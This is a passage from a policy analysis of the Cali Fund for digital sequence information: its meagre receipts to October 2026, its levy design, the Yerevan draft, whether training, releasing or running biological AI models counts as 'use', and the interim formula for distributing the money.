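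The value of a certificate is uncertain, because countries can still make their own claims on a company that has paid into the fund. Makowska-Curran lists Malaysia, Brazil and India among the countries that have extended their benefit-sharing laws to sequence data, and decision 16/2 only invites such countries to align their rules with the mechanism so that nobody has to pay twice. A certificate also doesn't protect a company that has broken a contract with a provider, and companies that hold one are still separately expected to share non-monetary benefits.

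The timing of payments is also unclear, especially for AI. The certificate covers benefits from the use of sequence data "for that year", which could mean the year a model is trained or the year it earns income. If a developer trains a model in 2027 and earns money from it until 2032, one payment could be enough under the first reading, but under the second the developer would have to keep paying for as long as the product sells. The wording supports the second reading slightly better, since contributions are a share of annual profit or revenue, but a company's lawyers could argue for either.

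Days after the Cali Fund opened, the law firm Covington called legal certainty a top priority for companies considering it. Law firms have an interest in finding legal uncertainty, but the governments' own papers support Covington's view. In late October 2026, twenty months after the fund opened, the certificates that companies would get for paying still did not exist. The COP17 Presidency asked ministers that month, in its letter *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, whether certificates should be issued "as soon as they are ready".

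### Receipts by October 2026

By 20 October 2026 the fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times. The British company Prozomix had paid $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM had paid $1,085, and the British company TierraViva AI had paid $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571 more. The fund's designers had mentioned about $1 billion a year in a preparatory document.

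The amounts suggest that the contributors were small firms or that the payments were token. At the indicative rates, $5,000 corresponds to $500,000 of profit or $5 million of revenue, and $1,000 corresponds to $100,000 of profit or $1 million of revenue. The large drug company in the example above would owe about 7,000 times as much as the fund has received in total. No major pharmaceutical company and no developer of a leading AI model has paid. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund* reported in May 2026 that the main users of sequence data were largely ignoring the fund.

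The shortage affects the mechanism's own administration, because governments decided that the fund would pay for the mechanism's operations. The Cali Fund's *2025 Annual Narrative Progress Report* (2026) says that the mechanism still has no secretariat of its own. Staff on partial loan from the Convention's secretariat do the work. In 2025 this included organising the selection of the fund's steering committee and supporting two of its meetings. Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the European Union have given money for this work.

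These staff have put much of their effort into persuading companies to contribute. The Convention's official page, *Multilateral Mechanism and the Cali Fund* (CBD, 2026), describes contributing as a way for companies to "demonstrate leadership" and manage risks. It also offers guides for governments and databases, with a warning that they are not an official interpretation of decision 16/2. A company cannot treat these guides as a binding answer on which basis applies, because only the governments can settle that question.

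### Why companies stay out

Competition is the simplest explanation. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a think tank in Paris, told AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. Makowska-Curran connects the problem to economic research on voluntary environmental agreements, which too few participants join because those who stay out still share the gains. The Cali Fund is an extreme case because a drug company that pays $50 million uses the same databases as a rival that pays nothing, and both benefit equally if the money helps conserve a forest.

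Companies talk more about the fund's design. They want assurance that national authorities will accept the certificate, so that they do not pay twice. According to Vishaish Uppal, a director at WWF-India, the main obstacle they cite is the lack of safeguards on how recipients will spend the money. Guilherme Cintra of the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations said the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on inaccurate assumptions about how researchers use data to discover medicines.

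The worry about overlap is justified in countries whose own laws cover sequence data, but much less so in countries without such laws, where companies would not be charged twice. Cintra's point about drug discovery is harder to judge without knowing which assumptions he means. Public sequences are only one input in making a medicine, alongside chemistry, clinical trials and a lot of private data. But the rate is only 0.1% of revenue, and a more accurate account of drug discovery would not obviously reduce the payment to nothing.

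None of these objections explains why large companies have not made even modest payments. One possible reason is that a company that pays anything accepts that the mechanism applies to it, which makes it harder to argue later that it owes nothing or to stop paying in a bad year. Companies may also be waiting for better terms, since governments had announced that they would revisit the rates in 2026. In March of that year, according to the steering committee's report to the CBD, the European Commission hosted an informal meeting in Leuven, Belgium, of about 40 people from governments, industry, research and indigenous peoples. They discussed how to get the mechanism working faster, including the conditions under which companies would contribute.

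### How much the fund could raise

Makowska-Curran applied the rules to company accounts, using the lower of the two bases for each company. If every eligible company paid, the fund would receive $3.6 billion a year, or about $166,000 per company on average. The hundred largest contributors would pay 27.6% of the total, or nearly $10 million each. The paper's results for Norway and the United Kingdom are broadly in line with separate national studies. For Norway, the estimate is $24.7 million, compared with $24.8 million in a study by the consultancy Menon Economics.

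The $3.6 billion is an upper limit because it counts companies by sector and size, including some that may not use sequence data and would therefore be exempt under decision 16/2. This matters most for information and AI services, where many companies sell software unrelated to biology. That category supplies 25.2% of the total, close to the 26.3% from pharmaceuticals. However, the estimate leaves out companies registered in the United States, which is not a party, and so misses a large part of the drug and AI industries.

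For a more realistic figure, Makowska-Curran gave each company a probability of paying, based on its sector's record in other voluntary schemes, whether its shares trade publicly and how heavily the sector relies on sequence data. With the paper's central values, the probability is 0.50 × 1.30 × 0.90, or about 59%, for a listed pharmaceutical company and 0.15 × 1.30 × 0.75, or about 15%, for a listed company in information and AI services. Applying the probabilities to all companies reduces the fund's estimated annual income to $929 million, with almost half coming from pharmaceuticals and 11.1% from information and AI services.

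The fund has so far received far less than this. Even if it started with a tenth of its eventual income, it would receive about $93 million in 2026, roughly 13,000 times what it had collected since opening. The paper's probabilities come from schemes that companies had reasons to join, such as sustainability initiatives that customers and investors recognise. Makowska-Curran acknowledges that there are no data on participation in a fund of this kind to check them against. For now the $929 million is better read as an estimate of what the fund might raise if governments gave companies similar reasons to pay.

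### A levy on the whole company

The Cali Fund asks companies to pay a share of their total profit or revenue, regardless of how much of it depends on sequence data. Makowska-Curran points out that the burden relative to use therefore varies widely between sectors. The mismatch between payment and use is greatest for diversified companies, including the largest AI developers.

A plant breeder that sells $1 billion of seed a year, nearly all of it developed with sequence data, would owe $1 million on the revenue basis. A software company with $300 billion in revenue and $90 billion in profit that sells a protein-design service bringing in $30 million would owe $300 million, ten times the service's revenue. If the company paid only on the service's revenue, it would owe $30,000. A sensible manager would close the service, or move it into a subsidiary and argue that the subsidiary is the "entity".

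Before the Cali conference, *Fair and Equitable Matrix-Based Sharing of Monetary Benefits* (Niebler, 2024), written for the Meridian Institute, proposed tying contributions to how closely a company's business depends on sequence data. It sorts companies into seven categories by their place in the chain from sequence to product. The proposal was meant to charge only companies with a real connection to the data and to spare smaller firms costs that would put them at a competitive disadvantage. In Cali, governments chose the flat rates but agreed to explore options that "take products and services into account".

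A levy on products would require each company to decide which of its products used sequence data. That would be difficult because drug researchers search public databases so routinely that many companies would struggle to name a recent medicine developed without them. Companies would have a financial reason to name as few products as possible, and an outside auditor would need access to confidential research records to check their claims. Counting only some products would also bring in less money unless the rate rose. If a third of the drug company's sales counted, the fund would need a rate of 0.3% to collect the same $50 million. IIFB (2026), a document from the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, reproduces draft text from August 2026 in which one option would have ruled out a products-and-services basis as "not practical".

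Makowska-Curran also gives the best defence of a rough levy. Provider countries bear the cost of conservation, companies profit from what it preserves, and the fund returns some of that profit. Copying a sequence damages no forest, so the payment is not a tax on harm and its rate does not have to match any damage. The rate can serve the fund's purpose without precisely matching each company's use. But if the payment represents a share of the benefits, it should bear some relation to them, and for the software company it bears almost none.

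Drug, seed and biotechnology companies probably need different rules from general AI developers and cloud providers. A levy on the whole company is simple and reasonably accurate for the first group, because most of their products depend on sequence data. For the second group, it is likely to produce either an unreasonable bill or no payment at all, and no payment is much more likely while the levy remains voluntary.

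### What changed in Yerevan

Under decision 16/2, governments were to set thresholds and rates at their next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026. The study they commissioned for this purpose covers contribution rates, their effects on the fund's income and on competitiveness, and how national and international standards distinguish small, medium and large companies. Several other questions were still open in the conference's final week. The COP17 Presidency invited ministers to a consultation on 28 October, led by the environment ministers of Zimbabwe and Norway, and asked whether companies should calculate their contributions on total revenue or be allowed to count only the products that use sequence data.

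The conference ended on 31 October after adopting nearly 50 decisions, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Carbon Brief reported that countries approved all the major negotiating texts. The contribution terms described below come from the president's draft, which the Convention issued without formal editing and which the closing session may have amended.

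The draft postpones the choice of rates. Governments would reaffirm 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue as indicative figures, take note of the study and send it, with its recommendations, to the eighth meeting of the Subsidiary Body on Implementation, a committee that prepares the conference's decisions. The reaffirmation does not mention the size thresholds, which appear to stay as they were in Cali. It also does not settle whether a company should use profit or revenue, or whether "entities" means corporate groups.

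Governments would also leave the products-and-services question open. They ask for views on, and a new study of, "proportionate contribution pathways" that could complement or refine the present approach, and for submissions on what direct and indirect use mean. The draft's preamble acknowledges differences among users, including those that make limited or initial use of sequence data, which is close to the argument the software company would make. The company still does not have the separate calculation it wants, but governments have not rejected it, as the August option would have done.

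Companies gain most from the draft's provisions on certificates. The steering committee would issue annual certificates on a transitional basis, as an incentive to pay, before the conference approves a permanent design. Meanwhile, it would work on their wording, legal effect, scope and verification. Governments would report any domestic procedures they need to recognise a certificate or give it legal force. The draft states only that certificates "may" provide legal certainty, which is a fair description while each country still decides what legal effect to give them.

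The draft also restricts who can get a certificate. Only users who pay in line with an earlier paragraph would qualify, but the paragraph it cites invites views on new ways to pay. The drafters probably meant the paragraph before it, which contains the rates. If so, a company that pays $1,000 would get a receipt but no certificate, unless the rates come to $1,000 for that company. Companies below the size test could be worse off, because the rates do not apply to them and it is unclear whether a voluntary payment would count.

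Finally, the draft sets up a working group, open to all governments, to develop the mechanism further and make recommendations to the next conference, in Quito in 2028. Governments will also review the mechanism's effectiveness there. The working group can meet only if governments first find the money for it.

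## Whether training or selling a biological model counts as using sequence data

Governments expect companies that use sequence data to pay into the Cali Fund, but they did not define "use". They named artificial intelligence among the sectors likely to include such companies. The missing definition matters little for a drug company whose researchers search GenBank every day. But an AI developer may read billions of sequences once, delete them and sell a model that contains none of them, so the definition of "use" can decide whether it owes anything.

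### What governments wrote

Under decision 16/2 of the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, payment depends on whether a company uses sequence data and belongs to a sector that benefits from the data in its commercial activities, as well as on the size test.

The phrase "directly or indirectly" appears twice in these conditions. Paragraph 3 of the annex uses it to describe how a sector benefits from sequence data. Under paragraph 5, a company in a listed sector owes nothing if it does not "directly or indirectly use" the data. The law firm Covington combines the two when it summarises the rule as a duty on anyone who benefits directly or indirectly. On that summary, a cosmetics maker could owe money because sequencing had made one of its ingredients cheaper. The decision's own wording is narrower because a company must also use the data, though indirect use is enough and nobody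 has defined that term.

Artificial intelligence appears in the last entry of the sector list, which covers companies offering scientific, technical or information services "related to digital sequence information on genetic resources, including artificial intelligence". This can mean that AI is itself a listed sector, or that AI services count only when they relate to sequence data. The narrower reading fits the grammar better, because "including" introduces an example of the services. IDDRI, the Paris think tank, describes the entry more loosely as IT services linked to AI. *Unlocking innovative potential and sharing value* (2026), the CBD Secretariat's guide for companies, rewords the entry as services "including those using artificial intelligence". That wording describes a laboratory service that runs AI software better than it describes the firm that trained the software.

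A company is not expected to pay simply because its sector is on the list. In slides for an informal consultation, the CBD Secretariat (2024) correctly counted listed companies that make no use of sequence data among those not expected to pay. Its later guide for companies names only public databases, academic institutions and public research organisations as not expected to pay. Its *Guide for Parties* tells governments that large entities in the listed sectors "should be making monetary contributions". An AI company that read only the guides could conclude that it was expected to pay because of its sector alone. Paragraph 5 does not make sector alone sufficient, and the guides cannot override it.

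In paragraph 9, governments exempted bodies that run public databases and "public research and academic institutions" from paying. It is unclear whether "public" also limits "academic", which would leave private universities outside the exemption. The secretariat's guides list academic institutions without that word. The exemption depends on the type of institution and does not mention its activities, so a state university that licenses a model for royalties appears to keep it, while a company that its professors founded does not. The exemption covers only monetary contributions, and all users, including universities, should share non-monetary benefits "as appropriate".

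### Training on public sequences

Training is the developer activity that most plausibly counts as use, because the model could not exist without the sequences. The Nagoya Protocol's definition of utilization fits training quite well, although decision 16/2 does not adopt that definition. The sector list also supports counting training as use, since AI developers handle sequence data mainly during training and an entry for AI would achieve little if training did not count.

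A developer could reply that the entry covers services and that training a model is not a service. That may be the right reading of the entry, but it affects which companies pay, not what counts as use. A company that trains a model and then sells access to it is providing a service that depends on the training.

Developers could also borrow a defence from copyright law, though it is much weaker here. When artists and writers sued AI companies for training on their work, the companies argued that their systems had only learned from the material and produced something new. In *Black Box Biotech*, a briefing for the South African advocacy group African Centre for Biodiversity, Jim Thomas (2024) expects developers to make the same argument about sequences. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the ideas free, so it matters a great deal whether a model copied the text or only learned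 from it. Benefit-sharing makes no such distinction. A breeder who compares a thousand rice genomes to find a gene that helps the plant survive drought also takes only a pattern, but is plainly using the genomes.

Covington objects that companies cannot plan around the word "use" when it is undefined. It imagines a company that downloads the published genome of an Amazon plant and screens it by computer for the sequences behind an anti-inflammatory compound. According to Covington, the company cannot tell whether the download or AI-driven product development would count as use. The doubt about the download is reasonable, since an unopened file benefits nobody. The doubt about the screening is less convincing, because the company has extracted the information it wanted and intends to build a product on it.

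The greater difficulty is that a plain reading covers too much, because governments set no minimum amount of use. Many scientific papers print sequences, so the maker of any language model trained on a large collection of papers would count as a user, just like a company that trained on all of UniProt. Governments probably did not intend this. They could exclude trivial use by setting a minimum share of the training data, but they would have to rely on developers to report that share honestly. Tu's test of chatbots on obscure proteins could expose a developer that falsely denied training on sequences in bulk, but it would probably miss small amounts.

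Models that learn only from proteins raise a further problem, because governments have not settled whether protein sequences count as sequence data. The phrase "directly or indirectly" makes this gap matter less, since a developer that trains on proteins translated from DNA records at least indirectly uses the DNA.

The mechanism covers only public data, so some training falls outside it. Basecamp Research, a London company, collects its own samples and keeps the sequences in a private database. Its new investors included Anthropic, Nvidia and the British government's AI fund (Ingham, 2026, *Basecamp Research raises $140m to train AI on the world's rarest DNA*). A company that trained only on such private data would owe the Cali Fund nothing for that training, though it might still owe money under its contracts. If it also trained on public sequences, as developers have good reason to do,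 that training would count as use under the mechanism.

### Releasing the weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives anyone who downloads them most of the value of the training. Publication is hard to describe as a new use of the sequences, because the developer does not consult them again. The more practical question is whether publication creates disclosure duties.

Those duties are in paragraph 10, which applies to bodies that operate "databases tools and models" dependent on sequence data and make "such information" publicly available. These bodies should tell users about the mechanism and warn them that earning money from the data may require sharing benefits. They should also require people who submit data to give the country of origin if they know it, and ask them to confirm that no restriction prohibits sharing the data.

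Read on its own, the phrase appears to cover Evo 2 and ESMC, which are models that depend on sequence data. Three details in the rest of the decision suggest that governments meant something else. In the main text, they agreed to explore "new tools and models, such as databases" for making sequence data available, where "models" means ways of organising access. In the list of factors for reviewing the mechanism, they described the bodies that act under paragraph 10 as operators of databases. Most of the duties also make sense only for an archive, since nobody submits sequences to a model's weights.

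Paragraph 10 therefore probably does not apply to a developer that publishes only weights. It applies more naturally to the data that some developers publish with the weights. Arc Institute's OpenGenome2 and Biohub's ESM Atlas make sequences available to anyone, and both organizations could easily add the notice about the mechanism to their download pages. They would have more trouble with the country of origin, because they copied the sequences from other collections and have no submitters to ask.

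The analysis would change if weights were themselves sequence data. One could argue that they are, because "information" in "digital sequence information on genetic resources" is a broad word and weights hold information taken from sequences. This argument is strongest where a model has memorised a sequence. Most leading chatbots can reproduce the sequence of the protein that makes a jellyfish glow, so their weights contain that sequence in about the same sense as a compressed file does. But memorised sequences are a small part of what a protein model learns, which is mostly regularities that many proteins share. None of the four scopes that experts considered for the term includes anything like a table of such regularities. It would also be hard to say which genetic resources the weights were information "on", other than all of them.

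Treating weights as sequence data would also perversely favor closed models, because the mechanism covers only public data. A small company that downloaded open weights would become a direct user of covered data, while a customer who paid a large developer for access to a closed model would not. Advocates of benefit-sharing would do better to treat weights as the result of using sequence data, which would cover the developer whether or not it published them.

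### Generating a new sequence

A biological design model may produce a protein that no organism has ever made. Such a protein has no country of origin, and nobody collected a sample of it. A company using the model could therefore argue that the design is not information "on genetic resources", and cite the exception that Akpoviri and colleagues make for wholly new sequences. Provider countries would answer that the design derives from natural organisms because the model learned from those organisms' sequences.

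Neither side has a good rule for the cases in between. A model may return a protein identical to the Malaysian mangrove enzyme, which is sequence data on any view. If a chemist then changes one of its 300 amino acids, the result is 99.7% identical and no longer natural, but few people would accept that the obligation had disappeared. Other designs, such as ESM3's fluorescent protein, have no close known relative. Governments could set a cut-off, say 90% identity, but companies would then have a reason to ask the model for proteins at 89%. Counting every generated sequence would be no better, because one model can produce a million designs overnight.

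It is more useful to look at what the company did than at what the model produced. A company that runs AlphaFold uses public sequences directly, because the program searches them for every prediction, whereas ESMFold2 can predict from its weights without that search. If only direct use counted, a company running AlphaFold would be using sequence data and one running ESMFold2 would not, although both asked the same question and relied on much the same collections. This is the best reason to treat running a trained model as an indirect use of its training data.

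The objection is that indirect use would then have no natural limit. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a protein for a school essay is also running a trained model. The other conditions exclude the student, who has no commercial activity, but not a large drug company whose staff once asked the chatbot a similar question.

### Selling a product designed with someone else's model

Selling a finished product is the step furthest from the original sequences. Covington gives the example of a food brand that buys a plant extract from a supplier that found it by sequencing genes. The brand itself "never looked at a single base-pair of data". Covington asks whether the brand owes money for this indirect benefit, and whether that would be a double payment if the supplier has already contributed.

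A sweetener already on sale raises the same questions. According to Thomas, in *AI's Large Looting Models?*, a study for the advocacy group ETC Group, Arzeda used AI to design an enzyme that converts one compound found in the stevia plant into another that tastes better. Splenda sells the resulting sweetener as natural, in competition with farmers who grow stevia, a plant first cultivated by the Guaraní people of Paraguay. If the AI learned from natural sequences, Arzeda is the more obvious user because it designed the enzyme. Splenda's position depends on whether selling the sweetener is indirect use, and on whether a sweetener is a supplement, since food appears on the sector list only under "food and health supplements".

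Those who want Splenda to pay can argue that governments would have had no reason to include "indirectly" if only companies that handled sequences counted. But the word can add something without covering every seller. It can cover a company that hires a laboratory to analyse sequences, or one that trains a model on proteins translated from DNA. Extending it to Splenda would also make supermarkets and restaurants users, and only the sector list would then keep them from owing money. Splenda therefore has a stronger case for not paying than a company that runs a design model itself.

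### Five developers

The table applies these readings to five kinds of developer. "Clear" means the wording of decision 16/2 covers the case on any sensible reading, "arguable" means there are good arguments both ways, and "outside" means the wording excludes it. Even in a clear case, the developer is only expected to share benefits, because the decision does not bind companies.

| Developer | Use of sequence data | Commercial activity in a listed sector | Payment expected |
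|---|---|---|---|
| University group that trains and publishes a model | Clear | Outside | Outside |
| Private non-profit that releases open weights | Clear | Outside, unless it earns money from the model | Outside; arguable if it earns money |
| Start-up that sells access to a model it trained on public data | Clear | Clear | Outside while small; clear once it passes the size test |
| Large drug company that adapts an open model | Clear | Clear | Clear |
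| General-purpose AI company whose chatbot learned protein sequences | Clear if the sequences were public; otherwise arguable | Arguable | Arguable |

The university group is the simplest case if its university is public. It used sequence data when it trained the model, but paragraph 9 removes any expectation that it will contribute money. It still has a duty to share non-monetary benefits, and publishing the model may partly fulfil that duty.

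Private non-profits such as Biohub and the Arc Institute are less clearly exempt, because paragraph 9 refers to "public" research institutions. They probably do not need the exemption, since payment is for users who benefit in their commercial activities. Company funding alone does not change this. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) describes a $300 million investment by Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs and Meta in open data for models that predict how cells respond to treatment. The companies are paying for data that anyone can use, not buying a product. If Biohub charged drug companies for a faster version of ESMC, however, it would have a commercial activity in a listed sector and would have to argue that a charity's income should be treated differently.

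The start-up fits the AI entry better than any of the others because it sells a service related to sequence data. Thomas cites a 2024 market survey that counted 97 companies in generative biology, three-quarters of them working on drug discovery. But the size test would exempt a young company with little revenue, even if it had raised $140 million, as Basecamp has.

The meaning of "use" hardly matters to the drug company at present. Thomas writes that the software company Salesforce trained its ProGen model on 280 million proteins, then tuned it on 56,000 more from the lysozyme family. A drug company that tuned an open model in the same way on public sequences would be using them directly. A company that only ran the model could at most call its use indirect, but its researchers almost certainly search public databases for other projects. Because the levy applies to the whole company, one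 such project is enough to trigger it, and further uses don't increase it.

General-purpose AI companies are the hardest to classify. Tu's test gives strong evidence that Anthropic's recent Claude models learned from protein sequences in bulk, but not that the sequences came from public archives. If they did, the training counts as use. The next condition is that the company offers a service related to sequence data. A chatbot that predicts proteins better than many specialised models is something like that, but it also earns money from unrelated uses such as writing emails and computer code. A lawyer for the company would argue that an ability is not a service, just as defining diseases in a dictionary does not put its publisher in the medical sector. A provider country's lawyer would reply that the company taught the chatbot about proteins because it expected customers to pay for the ability.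 That reply would be stronger if the company sold a product for biologists, and weaker if its models had only picked up a few sequences from scientific papers.

### Where money escapes and where companies pay twice

A hypothetical example shows how the definition of use changes the total paid in benefit-sharing. A cosmetics brand sells a cleanser that contains an oil-dissolving enzyme. Out of every $100 in sales, it pays $20 to the enzyme's maker, which pays $5 of that to the developer of the model it used. For simplicity, each company is large, has no other business and contributes 0.1% of its revenue.

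If everyone in the chain counts as a user, the developer pays 0.5 cents, the enzyme maker 2 cents and the brand 10 cents, a total of 12.5 cents. The $20 for the enzyme is in both the maker's revenue and the brand's, so the fund collects on it twice, and it collects on the $5 for the model three times. Economists call this cascading, and governments designed value-added tax to avoid it by letting each seller deduct the tax its suppliers paid. The Cali Fund has no such deduction. Its certificate releases only the company that paid, so the brand cannot rely on its supplier's certificate.

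Covington is right that this means paying twice, but the extra amount is small. On a $100 sale, charging only the brand would raise 10 cents, and the repeated charges add 2.5 cents. Confusion over who owes what probably costs companies more than the repeated charges do.

The fund loses much more under a narrow definition of use. If the brand does not count as a user, the fund receives 2.5 cents, a fifth of the full amount. It receives nothing if the model's developer is a non-profit, the enzyme maker only runs the model, and indirect use does not count. Companies then earn money from a model trained on public sequences, but neither they nor the developer has a duty to pay into the fund. This can happen without anyone planning it, because open weights are useful and most biologists want them.

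A developer that wanted to avoid benefit-sharing obligations could train a second model on proteins generated by a first. Microsoft already mixes synthetic proteins into its training data, though for scientific reasons. Under a rule limited to direct use, the owner of a model trained only on synthetic proteins could truthfully say that the model was not trained on natural sequences.

Even a wide definition would miss some value because of the sector list. The same enzyme might go into a product for cleaning up oil spills, and neither chemicals nor waste treatment is a listed sector. The list is indicative, so the fund's staff could still approach the company, but the company could easily reply that its sector is not listed.

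Charging everyone who trains, tunes or searches on natural sequences, and everyone who runs a model for commercial design, would close most of these gaps. Companies that only buy the finished ingredient could be exempt. The fund would still lose the brand's 10 cents, but a company could tell whether it had to pay by looking at its own laboratory rather than its suppliers'.

### Biopiracy and legal certainty

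The groups that want AI developers to pay call the collection of training data a new wave of biopiracy, a term campaigners have applied since the 1990s to companies that take biological material or traditional knowledge without consent. Thomas set out the argument in *Black Box Biotech*, a briefing that ETC Group and Third World Network reviewed before its publication in September 2024, weeks before the Cali conference. It urged governments to insist that companies training AI on sequence data were using it commercially and should pay into the global fund. Governments then put AI on the sector list but did not add the statement about training. Thomas also suggested a tax or licence on the use of sequences in training data. Developers would then pay at the start, so there would be no need to define indirect use.

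Thomas's later study for ETC Group puts more weight on consent. Many communities agreed to the collection of samples before generative AI existed, so they cannot have agreed to this use of the data. This is a strong objection, and no payment to a fund fully answers it. Thomas also argues that sequences become untraceable inside a model, which makes benefit-sharing nearly impossible. This is true of a contract between one provider and one user, but the Cali Fund does not depend on tracing, and Thomas himself called the problem an argument for a multilateral fund in his earlier briefing. He writes that the sequences used so far came largely from the global North, so the charge of biopiracy at the South's expense is more convincing for the new collecting expeditions than for the old archives. Payment would not satisfy ETC Group in any case, since Thomas argues in the study for ultimately rejecting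 the large-scale deployment of generative biology.

Third World Network reads the decision as obliging all users of sequence data to share benefits. On that reading, it matters less whether a developer is in a listed sector, because a university or charity that trains a model also has benefits to share. "Obliging" is too strong, since governments wrote only "should", but the network is right that the general statement about users comes before the rules on money and is broader than they are.

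On the other side, Covington argues that companies facing an open-ended cost will drop projects or switch to other methods, not that they owe nothing until governments define the terms. The writer, Bart Van Vooren, advises drug and technology companies and has represented industry on the fund's steering committee since April 2025, so he has a stake in the outcome and is unusually well informed. His claim that companies will drop projects is plausible for small firms, but he supports it with invented scenarios rather than real cases. People with very different sympathies share his complaint about the definitions. Inf'OGM's *The Cali Fund one year on the promise is fading* treats the missing definition of sequence data as the most significant of the fund's grey areas.

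The lack of a definition of "use" does not excuse a company, however. Governments agreed to set up the mechanism without defining "sequence data", and the secretariat's guide for companies states that benefit-sharing need not wait for a definition. They are therefore unlikely to let an undefined "use" stop them. In practice, the gap matters because payment is voluntary, and a company that wants to stay out can say in good faith that it does not know whether it is a user.

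Governments have discussed AI more openly in the Convention's work on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things by engineering methods. An expert group advised them to consider rules for AI data sets, foundation models and biological design tools, and to assess the effects on benefit-sharing. A scientific committee took up the advice in Nairobi in May 2024. According to Thomas, a small group of countries friendly to the biotechnology industry wanted to end the entire process of scanning for new technologies. The committee kept a proposal to study AI, but with much of its wording in brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on.

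### The call for views on "use"

Governments meeting in Yerevan in October 2026 considered the definition of "direct and indirect use" of sequence data but did not try to write one. The president's draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity invites governments, indigenous peoples, organisations and other interested parties to explain what they think the phrase means. The invitation does not mention AI, so it will be up to respondents to raise training, weights and generated sequences.

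Whether training or selling a biological model counts as using sequence data will matter more if governments also change how they calculate payments. Many companies would prefer to pay only on products and services that depend on sequence data. The basis for payment was the most divisive of the three sequence-data topics at a preparatory meeting in Nairobi in August, according to a co-chair's report in a United Nations transcript, and delegates left two options unresolved for Yerevan. Under the present levy, a drug company only has to decide whether it uses sequence data at all, but under a levy on products it would have to decide for every medicine, including those its chemists designed with a model someone else had trained. An AI company would have to decide which of its services depend on the sequences in its training data, and for a chatbot there may be no sensible way to do that.

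Under the draft, the secretariat would compile the submissions made under paragraph 6, but that paragraph sets the payment rates and doesn't invite submissions. Paragraph 8 contains the invitation for submissions on the meaning of "use". Staff will presumably compile the paragraph 8 submissions and pass them to the new working group. The group's recommendations are due at the Quito conference in 2028, where governments will also review the sector list, the effect of new technologies and whether the trigger for payment is suitable.

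## How the money would be divided, and benefits other than money

Under an ordinary benefit-sharing contract, the money goes to the country that provided the organism. The Cali Fund has no obvious recipient, because companies pay for using sequence data in general and a trained model contains no record of which sequences mattered. Governments therefore need a formula based on measures available for every country, and each possible measure favours a different group of countries.

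### What governments agreed in Cali

In decision 16/2, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity listed three criteria for dividing the money but did not set their weights: the richness of a country's biodiversity, the geographical origin of the genetic resources behind the sequence data, and the country's capacity needs for conservation. In a working paper that tests possible formulas and company payments, Makowska-Curran matches each criterion to a different idea of fairness. Paying for biodiversity sends money where biodiversity is richest, paying for origin returns benefits to the countries the data came from, and paying for need helps the countries least able to fund conservation themselves.

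Dividing the money by the origin of the genetic material comes closest to what countries agreed in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, but origin is by far the hardest criterion to measure. Governments noted that the data for this criterion are often incomplete or unrepresentative, and about six in seven entries in the sequence archives name no country.

They also agreed that at least half of the fund should go to needs that indigenous peoples and local communities, including the women and young people among them, identify for themselves. This share applies "where appropriate" and subject to national circumstances and law, and the money may pass through a government. The CBD Secretariat's guide for governments mentions that the money may pass through a government but leaves out the other qualifications. A community that its government does not recognise could therefore read the guide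 and expect more than the decision provides for.

The rest of the money is for developing countries and countries with economies in transition. They may spend it on conservation, biodiversity research, and the equipment and skills to produce and analyse sequence data. Each country names a body to receive the funds, such as a national biodiversity fund. That body must meet international financial standards and report its spending every year.

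Governments referred the formula for dividing the money to an expert group with 15 members nominated by governments, 7 by indigenous peoples and local communities, and 4 by other organisations. The group met in Montreal in May 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the second meeting of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group* (2026). Governments were due to settle the formula in Yerevan that October. The president's draft contains an interim formula and would postpone the permanent one to the Quito conference in 2028.

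### The interim formula at $150 million

The draft, which the closing session may have amended, authorises the fund's steering committee to distribute money before Quito only if the fund reaches $150 million. Half would go to countries and half to communities. The draft from the Convention on Biological Diversity divides the country half in three parts:

- 20% in equal shares
- 10% by income per person, with poorer countries receiving more
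- 70% by the Benefits Index for Biodiversity, a score that the Global Environment Facility uses to divide the money that richer governments give for environmental projects in poorer ones

Of the half set aside for communities, 90% is for communities in developing countries and economies in transition, divided among their countries using the same three-part formula. The other 10% is for communities in developed countries. If the fund held exactly $150 million and distributed all of it, the sums would be as follows.

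| Basis | To countries | To communities in those countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (20%) | $15 million | $13.5 million | $28.5 million |
| Income per person (10%) | $7.5 million | $6.75 million | $14.25 million |
| Biodiversity index (70%) | $52.5 million | $47.25 million | $99.75 million |
| Total | $75 million | $67.5 million | $142.5 million |

The remaining $7.5 million would go to communities in developed countries, such as the Sámi in Norway or the Māori in New Zealand. The provision does not explain how to divide it among them.

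If 150 of the Convention's 196 parties qualified for the country half, the government of a large forest country with 2% of the biodiversity index and 0.5% of the income part would receive $100,000 as an equal share, $37,500 for income and $1.05 million for biodiversity, or about $1.19 million in all. Its communities would receive another $1.07 million. A small, poor country with 0.1% of the index and 1% of the income part would receive $227,500 for its government and $204,750 for its communities. The large country has twenty times the biodiversity score but would receive only about five times the money, mainly because the equal shares guarantee each qualifying country a minimum.

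Actual payments would be somewhat smaller, because the fund also pays for the mechanism's own operations and governments may set aside part of it for training and other capacity-building.

Some threshold makes sense, because with the $7,085 that the fund held in October 2026, each government's equal share would be less than five dollars. But a $150 million threshold is high for a fund that large companies have ignored, even though three drug companies with $50 billion in revenue each could supply that amount in a year at the indicative rate. Companies have said they want safeguards on how recipients spend the money, and under this rule they cannot see any of it spent until others have paid in a great deal. A small trial would help, and the steering committee has discussed a pilot phase, according to the CBD.

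The committee's authority also expires at the end of the Quito conference. If governments don't agree on a permanent formula there, the fund could hold hundreds of millions of dollars with no rule for distributing them.

### A benefit-sharing fund with no term for origin

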